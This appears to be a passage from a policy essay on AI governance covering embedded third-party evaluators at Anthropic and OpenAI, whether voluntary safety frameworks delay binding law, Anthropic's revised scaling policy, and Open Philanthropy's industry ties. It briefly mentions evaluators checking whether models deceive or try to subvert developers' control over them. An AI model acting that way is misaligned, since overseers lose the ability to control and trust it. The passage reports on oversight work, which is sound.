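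Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this trust is misplaced. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and rejects Anthropic's comparison with the government examiners who work inside banks, because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. METR's finding about the early-warning threshold shows that it will contradict Anthropic in public despite its social ties. The objection about revocation is the most serious, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and METR lacks that protection however much integrity it has.

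OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them. It also obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

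Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. The narrow scope is understandable, since six people can't examine all of OpenAI in four months, but it would be a problem if the public mistook four limited projects for a general audit.

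METR is now working inside both companies, which shows how few groups can do this and means that a blind spot in its methods could affect both assessments. Access won't fix that, and Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A common standard would help. AEF-1, the first for AI evaluators, covers matters such as conflicts of interest and limits on access, and Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" in *The Launch of AVERI*. Philanthropists could also test the auditors directly by paying two teams to assess the same company separately, using the same evidence, and publishing how far their conclusions differ.

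## Does the funding help self-governance displace regulation?

Research on company safety practices could do harm if it made voluntary rules look so good that governments stopped trying to pass binding ones. The argument has four steps:

1. Independent researchers help to design and test a company's safety rules, which makes the rules more credible.
2. Lawmakers who find the rules credible feel less need to legislate, or less hurry.
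3. Voluntary rules protect the public less than a law would, because nobody can enforce them and the company can drop them.
4. The public therefore ends up less safe than if nobody had funded the research.

No critic appears to have made this argument specifically against Open Philanthropy's frontier company policy category. Its steps come from people who study or criticise voluntary commitments in general. Wildeford warns of "safety washing" in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* and points out that companies can withdraw from a commitment whenever they like, often with little consequence. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a public promise can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. The claim about delay comes from Malhotra, Monin and Tomz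 (2018), who argue in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* that companies can use modest voluntary rules to head off stricter public ones.

None of them blames philanthropists for making the rules credible, so that step is an inference, but a plausible one. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports a poll in which 43 percent of American adults thought AI companies' proposals for regulating their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while only 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. People would probably trust the same proposal more if it came from a university, so independent researchers could make the companies' rules more credible.

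### Whether voluntary rules delay laws

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments on how three groups that press for environmental regulation (voters, activists and government officials) respond when companies adopt voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

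The result for officials is the most worrying, because one might expect them to recognise a weak programme. Still, it may not fully apply to AI. Only twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, although they included most of the leading American ones. The experiments also measured what people wanted, but many other things affect whether a bill passes.

Voluntary action could even increase support for a law. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) suggest that when companies adopt practices such as selling cage-free eggs, people may conclude that companies are already dealing with the problem, or they may become more supportive of legislation. The second reaction would make sense if the companies had shown that the practice was affordable. A company would also find it harder to call a rule unworkable after following it for two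 years.

The public still supports AI regulation after several years of voluntary commitments by companies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people evaluated packages of AI rules with varying features. On average they preferred government authority to private authority, although Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. In the Verasight poll, 80 percent of Americans favoured letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. These surveys can't show whether support would be higher if companies had made no commitments.

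The harm from the delay depends on what the government would otherwise have done. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) built a mathematical model of companies, activists and a regulator. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. Where no regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which benefits activists. By this reasoning, voluntary AI rules would do the most damage in a country that was otherwise about to pass a strong law.

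The United States government was probably not about to pass a law regulating frontier AI. The companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 said they intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force, but no such federal regulations followed. President Biden imposed some binding requirements by executive order, but the order was later rescinded, while the voluntary commitments stayed in place. This means that the realistic alternative to a voluntary rule was sometimes no rule. It doesn't show that promises generally outlast laws, because an executive order is much easier to undo than a statute.

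Voluntary company frameworks did not stop California's legislature from passing an AI safety bill, Senate Bill 1047, about a year after the first frameworks appeared. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The evidence of displacement would be stronger if legislators cited company frameworks as their reason for opposing a bill, especially if they relied on research that Open Philanthropy had funded.

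### Whether companies keep their promises

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find faults, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

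A zero meant that the researchers had found no sufficient public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so these figures don't show that companies broke nearly half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some of the signatories mostly don't develop models, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each scored at least 60 percent.

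The study does establish that the public could not tell whether the companies had complied. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and had no monitoring system. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as success. Open Philanthropy asked for this kind of work in its call, and a regulator would need the same details to enforce a law.

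Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, shows that a company can drop a promise when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it also turned a demanding security standard, designed to stop governments from stealing model weights, into a recommendation for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a list of public safety goals that it does not treat as binding.

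Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that if it slowed down while its competitors did not, less responsible companies might take the lead.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. The first version of the policy already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But this provision was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding.

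Anthropic's promise to pause if necessary, which a legislator might have been told about in 2024, lasted less than two and a half years. The company has kept revising its policy since then, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. The promise's short life supports the claim that voluntary rules are weak. It is weaker evidence that they make lawmakers complacent, because Anthropic openly admitted that it couldn't manage the largest risks alone. Williams and Freund draw the natural conclusion that Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

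### How company practices became law

Wildeford describes voluntary commitments as a normal stage on the way to regulation. Early airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and the government later based formal rules on those practices. Wildeford doubts that AI can follow the same route safely, because aviation had decades to develop its standards and could learn from crashes that killed a limited number of people.

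AI frameworks have moved into law faster than that. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By February 2026, according to the company, California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice had all begun to require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund say that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for all three. The requirements go beyond a single document:

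- **European Union:** The AI Act imposes the legal duties, and the code of practice explains how to meet them. A company can decline to sign the code, but it must still comply with the Act. The code also calls for safety and security reports.
- **California:** Besides publishing a framework, large developers must submit quarterly reports on catastrophic risk and report critical incidents. As enacted in 2025, the law lets the state seek up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.
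- **New York:** An early version of the bill combined published safety protocols with annual third-party audits, according to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Anthropic's later summary of the act mentions the frameworks but not the audits.

People from organisations that Open Philanthropy supports contributed to a report that informed California's law. Newsom commissioned the report, by Bommasani and colleagues, after his veto. It backed public disclosure, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harm. One of its three leaders was the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and a researcher from GovAI reviewed the draft. The leaders took part in a personal capacity, so this is not evidence that a grant produced the law, but it shows how knowledge of company practices can reach a legislature.

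Critics can answer that the new laws require companies to publish a framework but let them choose most of its thresholds and tests. California's penalty gives those choices legal force, but a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, and California's law did not stop it from dropping its commitment to pause.

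The vetoed California bill would have gone further, for example by requiring annual outside audits. The frameworks may have made a weaker law look sufficient. But to show displacement, critics would have to argue that California would have passed a stronger law without the frameworks. Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill, so without the frameworks the state would probably have waited longer for a law.

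Company practices can also gain legal force through the courts. Wildeford notes that judges often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. Once most developers test for dangerous biological knowledge, a developer that skips the test becomes easier to sue. The same reasoning could protect a company that follows a poor industry standard, which is a good reason to fund independent research into which standards are poor.

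### The funder's replies and its priorities

Open Philanthropy can point out that the category covered practices that companies might "be required" to follow, and that the same call had separate areas for government policy and law. Applicants could therefore propose work on regulation, but the call doesn't show how much of that work received money.

In 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, wrote that "substantial regulatory guardrails on frontier AI companies are needed" and called the companies' safety precautions inadequate. He said that organisations his team supported regularly advocated policies that nearly all the frontier companies seemed to oppose. These statements make it hard to believe that the team wanted self-governance to replace law. However, Muehlhauser said that the AI teams spent almost no time advocating specific policies themselves, and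 that most of their funding went to training people and producing basic knowledge.

Jason Green-Lowe objects to that balance. He estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and argues that the ratio should be reversed. He thinks the field already has about a dozen good policy ideas but nobody to draft them as bills or persuade legislators to pass them. He attributes the imbalance partly to the grantmakers, among whom he counts four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate.

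His argument doesn't depend on research making companies look better. Even an excellent study of incident reporting could delay a law if the person who wrote it would otherwise have lobbied for one. If the field had 30 researchers and 10 advocates, moving five people from research to advocacy would cut research by a sixth and increase advocacy by half. This is a good argument for funding more advocates at the margin, but it doesn't establish that advocates should outnumber researchers. Legislators also need workable details, and some of Green-Lowe's dozen ideas may be bad.

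The ratio covers the whole field, so it can't show whether the frontier company category took people away from advocacy. Some of the researchers funded in that category might otherwise have worked for an AI company or on an unrelated subject.

### Ties to the companies

Open Philanthropy's links to the industry give critics another reason for suspicion. It once granted $30 million to OpenAI. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe a continuing dispute over whether the money sped up dangerous AI development. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say over safety. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the funder's two main donors, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

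Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and led the development of its revised policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes, "I take significant responsibility for this change," and says he had pushed for it for about a year.

Williams and Freund assessed the revision as researchers at GovAI, which published their analysis and is one of the funder's largest grantees in this area. The funder's former head led the policy they were judging. They first reacted badly to the loss of the commitment to pause, then became more positive, chiefly because they thought an honest, weaker policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also criticised Anthropic for still largely "grading its own homework". Nothing in their arguments suggests that the funder interfered.

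The funder's ties to Anthropic also don't imply that it would oppose regulation. A company that already has a safety framework loses little from a law that requires its competitors to write one. If the ties did bias the funder, they would more likely lead it to favour laws modelled on what Anthropic already does. The new laws match Anthropic's practices fairly closely, but that may be because the people who wrote them thought its framework was the best available starting point.

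Other critics accuse Open Philanthropy of promoting too much regulation. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and encourage licensing rules that protected the largest companies from competition.

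Premature regulation can do damage. Wildeford gives the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law whose reviews have delayed clean energy projects for years. This is a reason to test safety practices before making them compulsory, and the call invited researchers to do that testing.
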